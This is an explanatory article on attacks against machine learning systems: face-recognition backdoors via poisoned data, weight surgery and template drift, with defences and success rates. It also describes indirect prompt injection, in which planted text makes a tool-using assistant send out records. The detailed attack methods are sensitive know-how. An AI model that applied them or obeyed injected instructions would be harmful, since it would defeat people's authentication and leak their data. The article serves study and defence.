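# Tampering with machine learning systems to steal data or defeat authentication

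## What can be altered in a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software that uses a model to make some of its decisions. A model is a mathematical function that developers fit to examples instead of writing out as rules. Banks use models to recognise customers by their faces, and antivirus companies use them to screen files. Many offices run assistants built on language models, which generate text. These assistants can also send emails or look up records for a user. An attacker who tampers with a machine learning system may be able to steal private data or gain access as someone else.

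Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. It goes back at least to 2006, when a group used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field and reports that more than 11,000 papers on it appeared between 2021 and July 2024. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9. The draft focuses mostly on agents, which are programs that let a model take actions on its own. Comments close on December 18.

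### A face login, from photos to weights

Take a bank that wants customers to log in by looking at their phones. Its developers start with a large collection of photos, each with a label naming the person in it, and a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour are its weights. At first they are random, and training is the process of setting them. The training program runs a photo through the network, measures how far the output is from what the label calls for, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it does the same with the next photo, millions of times over. As a formula, training looks for

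Θ* = arg min Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where Θ stands for all the weights together, F_Θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on photo xᵢ, zᵢ is the label of that photo, and L measures the error. Nobody at the bank decides what any single weight should be. The examples settle that, so whoever can change the examples can change the weights.

The finished model turns any photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates for the face. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose this one has three. Ana's first photo gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), which the bank stores as her biometric template, the record it compares with every later login. The next morning her selfie gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), which is a straight-line distance of about 0.14 from the template. A stranger's selfie gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), which is about 1.14 away. If the bank accepts anything closer than 0.5, it lets Ana in and rejects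 the stranger. Deciding whether two images show the same person is called face verification.

The software around the model is fairly ordinary. An app runs the camera, and a liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of it rather than a photo, screen or mask. A database holds the templates, and a few lines of code compare the distance with 0.5 to decide whether to open the account. The model only produces a list of numbers, so an attacker can defeat the login without altering the model.

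Most banks would download a model that somebody else has already trained, called a pretrained model, rather than train the network from nothing. They would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, often private, set of data, such as photos of their own customers. The work is split up even more with generative AI, where, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. A bank that uses the application has to trust all of them.

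### Where an attacker can get in

A face login and an office assistant have six weak places between them, and the access an attacker needs varies a great deal.

- Training data is often open to outsiders. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants, and it seldom takes a break-in. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, lists public datasets, crowdsourced labelling and recycled user feedback among the openings. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and within a day users had steered it into anti-semitic statements. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a few of the domains behind them and replace the content.
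- Changing the weights directly takes more. The attacker needs write access to the model file, or control of the training run or its code. A third way is to publish a tampered pretrained model and wait for people to download it. That is a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a component that victims later download and trust.
- A model also comes with other files. The download usually includes settings and sometimes code that loads the model. A language model brings a chat template as well, a small script that formats every message before the model reads it. Someone who can publish or replace the download can change these files and leave every weight as it was.
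- Stored user records sit in a database. An attacker who can write to it, or who can trick the enrolment process, could put their own template in place of Ana's. The model would then work perfectly and admit the wrong person.
- Inputs need the least access of all, since anyone who can open the app can send it a picture. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an input x that makes the model f return a chosen output o, so that f(x + δ) = o. Such changes exist because training only approximates the line between right and wrong answers, and some inputs fall in the gap.
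- An AI assistant holds tools and permissions. It may be able to read a mailbox, search company files or change account settings. The attacker needs no account with those rights, only a way to get text in front of an assistant that has them.

That last route usually relies on prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. This works because an application joins its owner's instructions, the user's message and any documents it has fetched into one text. The model has no separate channel that marks which words are instructions and which are material to work on, so it can follow a sentence in the material as if it were an instruction.

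Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the assistant will fetch while working for somebody else. Indirect injection is more worrying for data theft because the assistant acts with the permissions of the victim, who may only have asked it to summarize the morning's email.

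The harm from a prompt injection depends mostly on what the owner has connected to the model. If an assistant can only write text on a screen, a successful injection produces a bad answer. If the same model can also access a customer database and send messages, the same injection can send records out of the company, with no change to the weights or the software.

### Backdoors, and the 2017 experiment that introduced them

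A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The feature of an input that sets it off is the trigger. A backdoor works like a second network that runs beside the normal one, checks for the trigger, and overrides the normal network when it finds it. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, since the user specifies the design or would notice the extra part, and so has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs.

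Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to plant a backdoor by data poisoning. They copied some of the training images for a network that reads handwritten digits, added one bright pixel in a corner of each copy and gave the copies false labels. After training, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than without the poisoning, too little for a buyer's accuracy test to pick up. Digits with the pixel got the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. A second network, for US road signs, labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the planted behaviour occurs as the attacker intended. The researchers then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part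 of the backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

In the digit test, Gu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who could change the training procedure freely, and in some runs they had to adjust its settings before the poisoned data had the intended effect. That much control is realistic for a company that trains models for others, or for someone who uploads a pretrained model. An outsider who can only add a few pictures to a public dataset has a harder task, and often cannot choose the labels either.

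### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights. Against the face login, the attacker can use them to calculate which way to change each pixel of a photo so that its embedding moves towards Ana's, then adjust the photo and repeat until the distance drops below 0.5.

With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. If the app shows a match score, the attacker can change the photo slightly, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. An app that answers only yes or no reveals less, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. A login that locks after five failures would stop that kind of search. It would not stop an attacker who trains a substitute model on their own computer, alters the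 photo to fool that model, and then submits it to the real system, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks more broadly, to include full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, and they call everything between white-box and black-box attacks gray-box. They say researchers assume this much knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. A white-box attack that succeeds in the laboratory therefore doesn't show how likely an outsider without that knowledge is to succeed. White-box access is normal, though, for models that anyone can download.

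An attacker who can read a model's weights cannot necessarily change them. Anyone can read the weights of a public model, but altering a bank's copy requires write access to the bank's systems or a position in its supply chain.

### Sorting attacks by stage and goal

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by stage and goal. An attack happens either during training, while the model's weights are still changing, or during deployment, when the finished model is in use. The main goals are to violate integrity, privacy (which security engineers more often call confidentiality) or availability, the categories computer security has long used.

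| Goal | Attack during training | Attack after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the system gives the answer the attacker wants | Mislabelled photos plant a backdoor, and anyone in a certain pair of glasses matches Ana | An impostor wears frames with a pattern calculated to move the embedding towards Ana's |
| Privacy: the system gives up restricted information | Planted examples make the model leak more about other people's records | An outsider works out whether Ana's photos were in the training data |
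| Availability: the system stops being usable | Wrong labels ruin the model's accuracy, and it turns customers away | A flood of costly inputs slows every login |

Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. If that data came from patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone was among them amounts to knowing the diagnosis, though the attack may seem harmless against a face login. In the simplest version, the attacker checks whether the model's error on the record is unusually low. Training reduces the error on the training examples, so a low error suggests that the record was one of them.

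Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants the behaviour during training and must present the trigger after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both the training data and the later inputs. For generative AI, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which users try to get past a model's restrictions on harmful output. Misuse is a large, separate subject that has little to do with stolen data or false logins.

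The goals overlap in practice, because defeating authentication is often the first step in stealing data. An impostor who passes the face check has violated the integrity of the model's decision, but *Security and Privacy* is also right to classify biometric login under confidentiality, because the login keeps other people out of Ana's account.

### Altering a system, manipulating one, and hacking with AI

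An attacker can tamper with a machine learning system by altering it or by manipulating it. Alteration is a lasting change to the training data, the weights, an accompanying file or a stored template. Manipulation leaves all of these unchanged and relies on inputs, such as a doctored image or a prompt injection. After manipulation, the system is the same as it was before the attack, although the next attacker can still exploit the flaw. An altered system keeps misbehaving until somebody finds and removes the change, which can be difficult with a backdoor.

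Manipulation can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake sites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, not the elaborate mathematical attacks in the research literature. Holding a printed photo or a deepfake up to an untampered camera is also common, but it is impersonation rather than tampering. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

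Using AI as a hacking tool is different from tampering with it. When a criminal has a language model write phishing emails or search a program for bugs, the model is doing what its operator wants, and the victim may not own any AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* also treats the security of AI systems separately from attacks that use AI (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the agency's current term for AI). One incident can involve both. If an attacker uses one model to write the prompt injection that hijacks another, only the hijacked model has been tampered with.

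## A face recognition model edited to accept the wrong person

An attacker who can change the weights of a face recognition model may not need poisoned photos or a sticker to trigger the backdoor. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) edited a public model so that it treated two people, picked in advance, as the same person. A similar edit made the model fail to match different photos of one chosen person. In both cases, the trigger is the person's ordinary face. The researchers call the technique weight surgery because it makes one calculated change to the model's last layer, without any training.

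### Comparing two faces by angle

The bank's login in the example above measured the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Many face recognition systems compare directions instead. Picture each embedding as an arrow from the origin. The system ignores how long the arrows are and uses only the angle θ between them, which follows from

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Ana's selfie is about 7° from her template, and the stranger's selfie is about 71° from it. With a threshold of 40°, the bank would still let Ana in and reject the stranger.

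FaceNet, the widely used model that Zehavi and colleagues attacked, scales every embedding to length 1 and then compares squared distances. This is equivalent to comparing the angles between embeddings, because the squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2(1 − cos θ), which grows with the angle θ between them.

FaceNet turns a photo of 76,800 numbers (160 by 160 pixels in three colours) into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training pulls photos of the same person into a narrow cone of directions and pushes the cones of different people apart. A space with 512 dimensions has room for a huge number of cones that are nearly at right angles, so the model also works on people who were not in its training data, and a bank can enrol a new customer without retraining it. The separation isn't perfect, and wherever the developers set the threshold for a match, a few pairs of photos will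 fall on the wrong side.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Zehavi and colleagues envision a supply-chain attack in which the attacker downloads a public face model, edits it, and uploads the result as a fine-tuned version that supposedly works better for some purpose. Developers who fine-tune a face model often retrain only its last layers, so an edit confined to the last layer looks like ordinary fine-tuning.

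The attacker has white-box access to the public model but cannot touch the training data, retrain the model or add neurons. They don't know who will be enrolled in the finished system or what threshold its developers will choose, and they have no access to it once it is running. Besides the weights, they need only some photos of the people they want to target. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an attacker who controlled the training.

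The attacker needs so little access because the last layer is simple. It multiplies a list of numbers h from the previous layer by a matrix W to produce the embedding Wh. Most face models apply no nonlinear operation after that. To apply a further linear operation P to every embedding, the attacker can replace W with PW. The new matrix is the same size as W, so the network's design doesn't change.

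### Merging two people

The operation that Zehavi and colleagues use is a projection, which flattens space along one direction, much as the midday sun flattens an object into its shadow. If x is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, then

P(v) = v − (v · x) x

The term v · x measures how far v extends along x, and the formula subtracts that part. Two points that differ only along x end up in the same place.

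To merge two people, the attacker runs photos of each through the model, averages each person's embeddings, and scales the two averages to length 1, giving vectors a and b. The attacker then chooses x to point along a − b. The projection P sends a − b to zero, and since P is linear, P(a) − P(b) = P(a − b) = 0, so a and b project to the same point.

Suppose, in three dimensions, that the first person's vector is a = (1, 0, 0) and the second person's is b = (0, 1, 0), which are 90° apart. Their difference is (1, −1, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives x = (0.707, −0.707, 0). For the first person, a · x = 0.707, so the part to subtract is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0). For the second person, b · x = −0.707, so the part to subtract is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which also leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0). The angle between the two vectors has gone from 90° to zero. A third person's vector at (0, 0, 1)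 has no part along x, so it is unchanged.

The embeddings of a person's photos are spread around their average, and merging increases the angles between them. Suppose two photos of the first person give (1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1), about 11° apart. The projection moves them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.1). The distance between them is the same, but the vectors are shorter, so the angle grows to about 16°. Some pairs of photos of the same person could now miss the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the space along the merged direction by a factor of about √2, which brings the angle back to 11°. Stretching is also linear, so it goes into the same matrix. A larger factor would produce more false matches between the two targets but would distort everyone else's embeddings more.

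### Scattering one person

To make a person unrecognisable, the attacker projects out that person's own average embedding. Suppose the average is (0, 0, 1) and two photos of the person give (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995), which are only about 11° apart. The projection deletes the last coordinate, leaving (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). Both vectors are now very short, but the system compares only their directions, which are 180° apart, so it finds no match.

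The deleted coordinate held what the photos had in common, which identified the person. The remainder reflects differences between the photos, such as lighting or pose. In 512 dimensions these remainders point in many directions, and two of them will usually be close to a right angle apart, which is far enough to miss the threshold.

The two edits suit different crimes. Merging lets either of two people use the other's passport. It could also create a false sighting if police use the model to link images from street cameras. Scattering hides a wanted person from cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list, and stops police from linking sightings of the same unknown person in different streets.

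### Why other people still match

For two arrows of length 1 that rise at the same angle φ above the flattened plane, Zehavi and colleagues derive

1 − cos θ_before = cos² φ · (1 − cos θ_after)

An unrelated person's embedding points in an essentially random direction relative to x. On average, 1/512 of its squared length lies along x, so cos² φ averages 511/512 and the angles barely change. For two merged people who started at right angles, φ is about 45° and cos² φ is one half, so the angles widen, and the stretch corrects this. For a scattered person, φ is close to 90° and cos² φ is close to zero, so even tiny angles become large.

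In three dimensions, one third of a vector's squared length would lie along x on average, and the same edit would noticeably impair recognition of everyone. The attack works well on real models because they have hundreds of dimensions, so removing one does little damage.

### Results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues used nine tenths of each target's photos to calculate the edit and tested it on the rest, with 100 attacks in each setting. After they merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, the model matched photos of one to photos of the other 98.47% of the time. For three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities, such as Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, the rate was between 98.14% and 98.46%. The researchers also scattered ten celebrities, one at a time, and the model then failed to match two photos of the same celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases.

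They measured the effect on other people with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark of 6,000 pairs of photos. The unedited model got 99.35% of them right. In most tests the edited model lost less than 0.05 percentage points, or fewer than three extra mistakes. The largest loss from a single celebrity edit was 0.12 points, so a buyer who compares benchmark scores would see nothing unusual.

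One model can also hold several backdoors. When all ten celebrities were scattered in one copy, the success rate for each fell by at most 1.01 percentage points, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%. With four merges in one copy, that accuracy was 98.98%. The researchers calculated each edit as if the model had no other backdoors, so different attackers could add their own without knowing about each other. Backdoors planted by training are harder to combine, because training a model on new data tends to erase old behaviour.

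Merging worked better with the celebrities than it typically does. With randomly chosen targets, the results depended on which of two datasets the model was trained on, and even more on how strict its threshold was.

| Model's training data | Benchmark | Two people merged | One person scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 94.82% | 97.41% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 89.73% | 97.67% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 77.48% | 99.48% |
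| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 67.52% | 99.53% |

SLLFW is a version of LFW in which the photos of different people show look-alikes. The researchers set the threshold angle separately on each benchmark, and it has to be smaller to tell look-alikes apart. More of the merged pairs therefore fail to match, while scattering gets slightly easier. Developers who tune a face login on look-alikes would weaken the merging attack without knowing it was there, but a success rate of two thirds is still high. Zehavi and colleagues cite an earlier attack that also edited a face model's weights to allow impersonation and succeeded only about 37% of the time.

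### The rank check

The basic edit leaves a trace in the weights. After the merge in the three-dimensional example, the first two coordinates of every embedding are equal, so the outputs fill a plane instead of the whole space. The matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can cover, has dropped by one.

Training is noisy, so the last layer of a normal FaceNet model almost certainly has the full rank of 512. One projection lowers the rank to 511, and ten lower it to 502. Anyone with the file can calculate the rank without any photos or knowledge of who the targets are. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space in each of its independent directions. Zehavi and colleagues confirmed that the edit produces a singular value of zero and hardly affects the others.

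They also describe a variant of the edit that passes this check. A missing rank is therefore good evidence of tampering, but a full rank doesn't rule it out. Most other backdoor detectors search for a trigger pattern, which this edit doesn't have. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) instead compares a suspect model's embeddings with those of a second model that is known to be clean.

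### A master key made by training

With weight surgery, the attacker has to do a separate merge for each victim and choose each victim before the model goes into use. The older attack in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) has neither limit, because it trains the model to match one person's face with every enrolled user, including users who enrol later.

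In Guo and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is a company that trains the model for a customer and controls the whole process. The training data consisted of more than 20 million pairs of photos, each labeled "same person" or "different people". In 1% to 3% of the pairs, the researchers replaced one photo with a picture of the attacker and set the label to "same person". They did this three times, with each of the three researchers playing the attacker once. They used ten photos of the attacker for training and three more, taken with other cameras and in different light, for testing.

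They then tried to log in as each of the 5,749 people in LFW. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, a single attempt succeeded between 85% and 98% of the time. The lowest rate came from a photo taken from the side, whereas most of the training photos showed the face from the front. When the system allowed three attempts, about 99% of the impersonations worked, compared with 1.5% to 2.7% on a clean model. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, three attempts were enough about 85% of the time. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 94.51% to between 93.14% and 94.36%, though by more than it does with weight surgery.

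The master key worked so well partly because this older network makes its decision with two further layers of neurons, which can learn an exception for one face. These layers learn to answer yes or no from the differences between the two faces' features, rather than comparing an angle with a fixed threshold. Guo and colleagues trained only these layers.

A master key is much harder to make for a system that compares angles. If the enrolled users' embeddings are at right angles to each other, the squared cosines of the angles between an impostor's embedding and theirs add up to at most 1. The impostor's embedding could be 45° from two users' embeddings at once. With a hundred users, the closest it could be to all of them at once is about 84°, far outside any sensible threshold.

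Later experiments are consistent with the geometry. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried to plant master keys in five modern face models that compare angles. A master key is meant to let an attacker wearing a trigger pattern match many ordinary users. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest on the models that had trained badly anyway.

### Backdoors in a complete pipeline

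All the results on weight surgery come from photo files that the researchers fed straight into one model. In a working system, a detector first finds the face in the camera image and marks points such as the eyes and mouth. An alignment step uses those points to rotate and scale the face to a standard position. After a liveness check, the recognition model produces an embedding for the matching step. Each stage changes or filters what the next one receives. Alignment raised FaceNet's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026).

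Many published backdoors would fail in the recognition model itself, regardless of the rest of the pipeline. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoors designed for models with a fixed list of people perform poorly on models that must handle strangers, the kind a bank or border agency needs. They got backdoors to work on such models by changing how training measures error, so their attacker has to control the training.

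Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor, and then tested whether backdoors still work in a full face recognition pipeline. They built 20 combinations of detector, liveness check and recognition model and tried 15 attack scenarios, with a backdoor in only one of the three models at a time. Most of the attacks need an insider to enrol while wearing the trigger. Afterwards, anyone who wears the same trigger matches the insider's template.

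An attack's survival rate is the product of its success rates at each stage. In the pipeline reported in most detail, the detector found 99.0% of faces carrying a small square pattern, but the liveness check let through only 20.5%. The poisoned recognition model matched 97.8% of pairs in which both faces carried the pattern, so the survival rate was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. A faint wave pattern across the whole face passed the liveness check more often and survived 71.3% of the time. An attack that almost always works on an isolated model can therefore fail four times out of five in a full system, and a liveness check can stop it without being designed to detect backdoors.

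In that pipeline, a backdoor in the face detector worked better than one in the recognition model, with a survival rate that reached 93.4%. A poisoned liveness check, which *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) also examines, gave a rate of up to 82.5%. The poisoned detector marked the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment step produced a crooked face. The clean models later in the pipeline had not been trained on such faces, and they accepted them as live and matched them with each other.

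Most of these figures come from patterns the researchers added to image files. In a physical test, they trained a recognition model to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding one over two days. The attack worked about 70% of the time when both photos came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. It also failed if a hand covered two sides of the note. Another trigger, a printed pattern that a poisoned detector mistakes for a face, worked more than 95% of the time. *FIDA* (2026) uses subtler triggers, such as makeup or eyebrow shape, that look like normal variation between people, but it does not show that they work reliably in front of a real camera.

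Le Roux and colleagues did not test weight surgery. Its success rate would probably drop less from stage to stage than it did for these triggers, because a real face has nothing added that could make the detector or the liveness check reject it. The main uncertainty is in the last two stages, where the embedding of a live camera image has to be close enough to the average that the attacker calculated from other photos.

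### What it would take at a passport gate

Every result in this section comes from a laboratory, and a border crossing has defences besides the face model. Frontex (2016), the European Union's border agency, describes an automated gate as one or two physical barriers with a document reader, an instruction screen, a device that captures the traveller's face or another trait, and software to manage them. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) also cover passport checks, in which the gate verifies the digital signature on the chip, tests whether the certificate behind it is valid, and checks that nobody has altered the data.

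These checks make it hard to put a new photo on the chip. Merging avoids the problem because the passport is genuine and only the traveller is wrong. To get through, the attacker would need:

- The edited model inside the gate. The supplier would have to build its product on the attacker's upload, or someone with access to the supplier's systems would have to swap the file. A supplier that trains its own model from scratch never touches the public copy.
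- A last layer that stays as the attacker left it. In the experiments, the researchers froze the network after the edit and adjusted only the threshold. A supplier that retrained the layer on its own photos might undo the merge.
- Photos of both people before the edit. The attacker has to know who will travel on whose passport at the time of the upload, which could be months or years before the gate opens.
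- The other person's real passport, which must still be valid.
- A threshold that is loose enough. The attacker doesn't know it in advance, and on the look-alike benchmark about 23% to 32% of merged pairs failed to match, depending on the model.

Attacks that rely on an accomplice and a trigger are also harder to use at a border, because the trigger would have to be in the official passport photo. They are better suited to a company's door or a phone app, where users enrol themselves. Scattering doesn't help at a border gate, because the traveller would fail to match their own passport.

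Officers also watch automated border gates. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2016) cover a monitoring and control station and procedures for travellers whom the gate cannot process. An officer who glanced at the screen would notice Morgan Freeman travelling as Scarlett Johansson, so a careful attacker would merge two people of the same sex and similar age, whose photos an officer might also confuse.

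## Poisoned data in biometric login and malware screening

An attacker needs access to the model file to edit a face model's weights directly, but many systems also learn from data that outsiders can supply. A phone's face login may store new pictures of its owner, and an antivirus company retrains its model on files that strangers upload. An attacker can corrupt either system by supplying poisoned data.

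### A face login that keeps learning

Faces look different with age, beards and lighting, so some login systems update the stored template. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which can add a new sample after a successful login, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the right passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello login asks for a PIN or password before it updates. Where updates need no such confirmation, an attacker can log in with a series of disguises, each just close enough to the template to pass. The system adds each one to the template, which gradually changes until the attacker can log in without a disguise.

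Suppose that each face gives a single number. The victim's template holds ten samples, all at 0, and the system accepts any face within 10 of their average. The attacker's face is at 15, so the system rejects it. A disguise that reads 10 passes, and the system adds it to the template, which moves the average of the eleven samples to 0.91. The next disguise can read 10.91. If the template has n samples with average c, and the threshold is t, a disguise at the limit gives a new average of

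c + t / (n + 1)

After six disguised logins, the average is 4.52 and the attacker's real face is still 10.48 away. The seventh moves the average to 5.11, which puts the real face 9.89 away, close enough to log in without a disguise. The victim is 5.11 from the average, so they can still log in and notice nothing.

The number of disguises the attacker needs depends on how the system compares and stores samples. If the system measures the distance to the nearest sample instead of the average, one disguise at 10 is enough, because the attacker's face is only 5 away from it. If the system keeps only the ten latest samples, the attacker gets in after five disguises. Three more logins with the attacker's own face would then lock out the victim, who may enrol again and undo the attack.

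Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten enrolment photos for each victim. Their attacker has white-box access to the recognition network and knows how updates work, but has never seen the template and has only one photo of the victim. The attacker wears glasses with coloured frames as a disguise. A program calculates frame colours that move the attacker's embedding part of the way towards the victim's, and each step needs a new pair. The attacker rehearses on other people's photos to judge how far each step can go. At least 79% of the disguises chosen this way passed.

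An attack counted as a success once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The results for FaceNet, including failed attempts, were:

| How the system compares a face with the template | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average sample | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The same, with more weight on recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance to the nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

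Two other networks gave similar results, and the success rate after ten attempts was above 70% in every setting. The success rate fell to around 15% when the attacker had to design the glasses using a different network from the one under attack. In most of the failures, the attacker never found a pair of glasses that passed.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a phone in daily use. The researchers added the glasses to photos digitally, so the attack did not have to get printed frames past a real camera or a liveness check. They also started with only ten samples. In the one-dimensional example, shifting a template with 100 samples far enough would take about 65 disguised logins, and the owner's own logins would keep pulling the average back. The nearest-sample rule lacks this protection, because one bad sample does the same damage however many good ones there are.

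As a countermeasure, Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of updates. In the example, every malicious sample lies above the average, while the owner's own samples would fall on both sides. With real embeddings, the system finds the direction from the template's average to each new sample and measures the angle between consecutive directions. If the angle is too small, it removes the samples. By the second malicious sample, this check had caught more than 99% of attacks, and the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time.

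The check also flagged 5% to 8% of genuine updates. Glasses were the hardest case, with error rates of 11% to 15%, because they too shift an owner's embedding in a consistent direction. A false alarm does little harm, since the system just doesn't learn from one picture. A bigger weakness is that the check compares consecutive updates. The experiment presented the malicious samples one after another, but on a real phone the owner would often log in between the attacker's visits.

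### Sunglasses that work as a key

Poisoned training images can let many people impersonate the same employee, whereas a poisoned template gives access to one person's account on one system. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an insider on the team that collects photos for an office's face recognition system. The insider, who doesn't know the model or the rest of the training data, pastes a picture of a particular pair of sunglasses onto photos of various people and labels them all as one employee who can open most doors. After training, anyone who wears those glasses should pass as that employee.

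The attack succeeded around 90% of the time with 57 poisoned photos among about 600,000. Accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model, and other glasses never set off the backdoor. The poisoned photos had more influence than their share of the training data, about 0.01%, suggests. The dataset averaged roughly 470 photos for each of its 1,283 people, so about a tenth of the photos with the target's name would have been fakes. The model also chose from a fixed list of people, and Voth and colleagues found backdoors easier to plant in recognisers of this type.

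To make the poisoned photos less suspicious, Chen and colleagues made the sunglasses 80% transparent in the training photos and fully visible at login. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned photos. The choice of glasses mattered more, as the same method worked only 7% of the time with large black-framed reading glasses. A filter that discarded the 5% of training photos furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing backdoors from trained models, later reproduced the sunglasses attack with a 100% success rate.

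Results with real glasses were mixed. Five friends of the researchers posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, and the researchers tested each person on a model that had not been trained on that person's face. With 40 poisoned images, half of them real photos of the other four friends, the attack using sunglasses succeeded every time for two people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

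### Poisoning the liveness check

Chen and colleagues gave their poisoned photos false labels, which a careful reviewer could spot. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes an attack on liveness checks that needs no false labels. The attacker picks one spoof, such as a video of a face on a phone screen, and uses a neural network to hide its facial features inside photos of live people. These photos look almost unchanged and keep the label "live". A model trained on them may then accept the chosen spoof as live while still rejecting others. To get into Ana's account, the attacker would need a spoof that shows Ana, so that the recognition model accepts it too.

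This attack needed far more poisoned data than the sunglasses attack. With half of the images poisoned, one liveness check accepted the chosen spoof every time, but its average error on other images rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, which a developer might well notice. A second check accepted the spoof every time at 60% poison, and its error fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%. On another dataset, the attack succeeded only 43% of the time at 80% poison. It is unclear from the paper whether these percentages refer to the live images or to the whole training set. Either way, the attack is more practical for a company that supplies training data than for an outsider who contributes a few pictures.

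### Finding and cancelling face triggers

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, try to catch triggers before they reach the face recogniser, both during training and at login. Five vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, each check an image for a trigger, and the majority decides. The system corrects flagged images instead of discarding them, by adding small, calculated changes that cancel the trigger's effect, so a genuine user flagged by mistake can still log in.

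Wahida and colleagues report that the system detected and corrected every poisoned image in tests on three datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. A weaker, earlier defence from some of the same researchers, described in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022), reduced the attack success rate to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.4%.

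The vote helps only if the five models make different mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, but five models that all miss the same eyebrow make-up are no better than one. The method is also best suited to visible triggers, such as stickers, masks and make-up. The poisoned samples in the liveness attack show very little visible change, and after weight surgery the trigger is an ordinary face with no added mark to detect.

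### Harmless files that help malware through

Antivirus companies need millions of example files to train their models, and many come from platforms where anyone can upload a file. These platforms run each upload through a set of antivirus engines and label it according to their verdicts. An attacker can therefore contribute training data but cannot choose its label.

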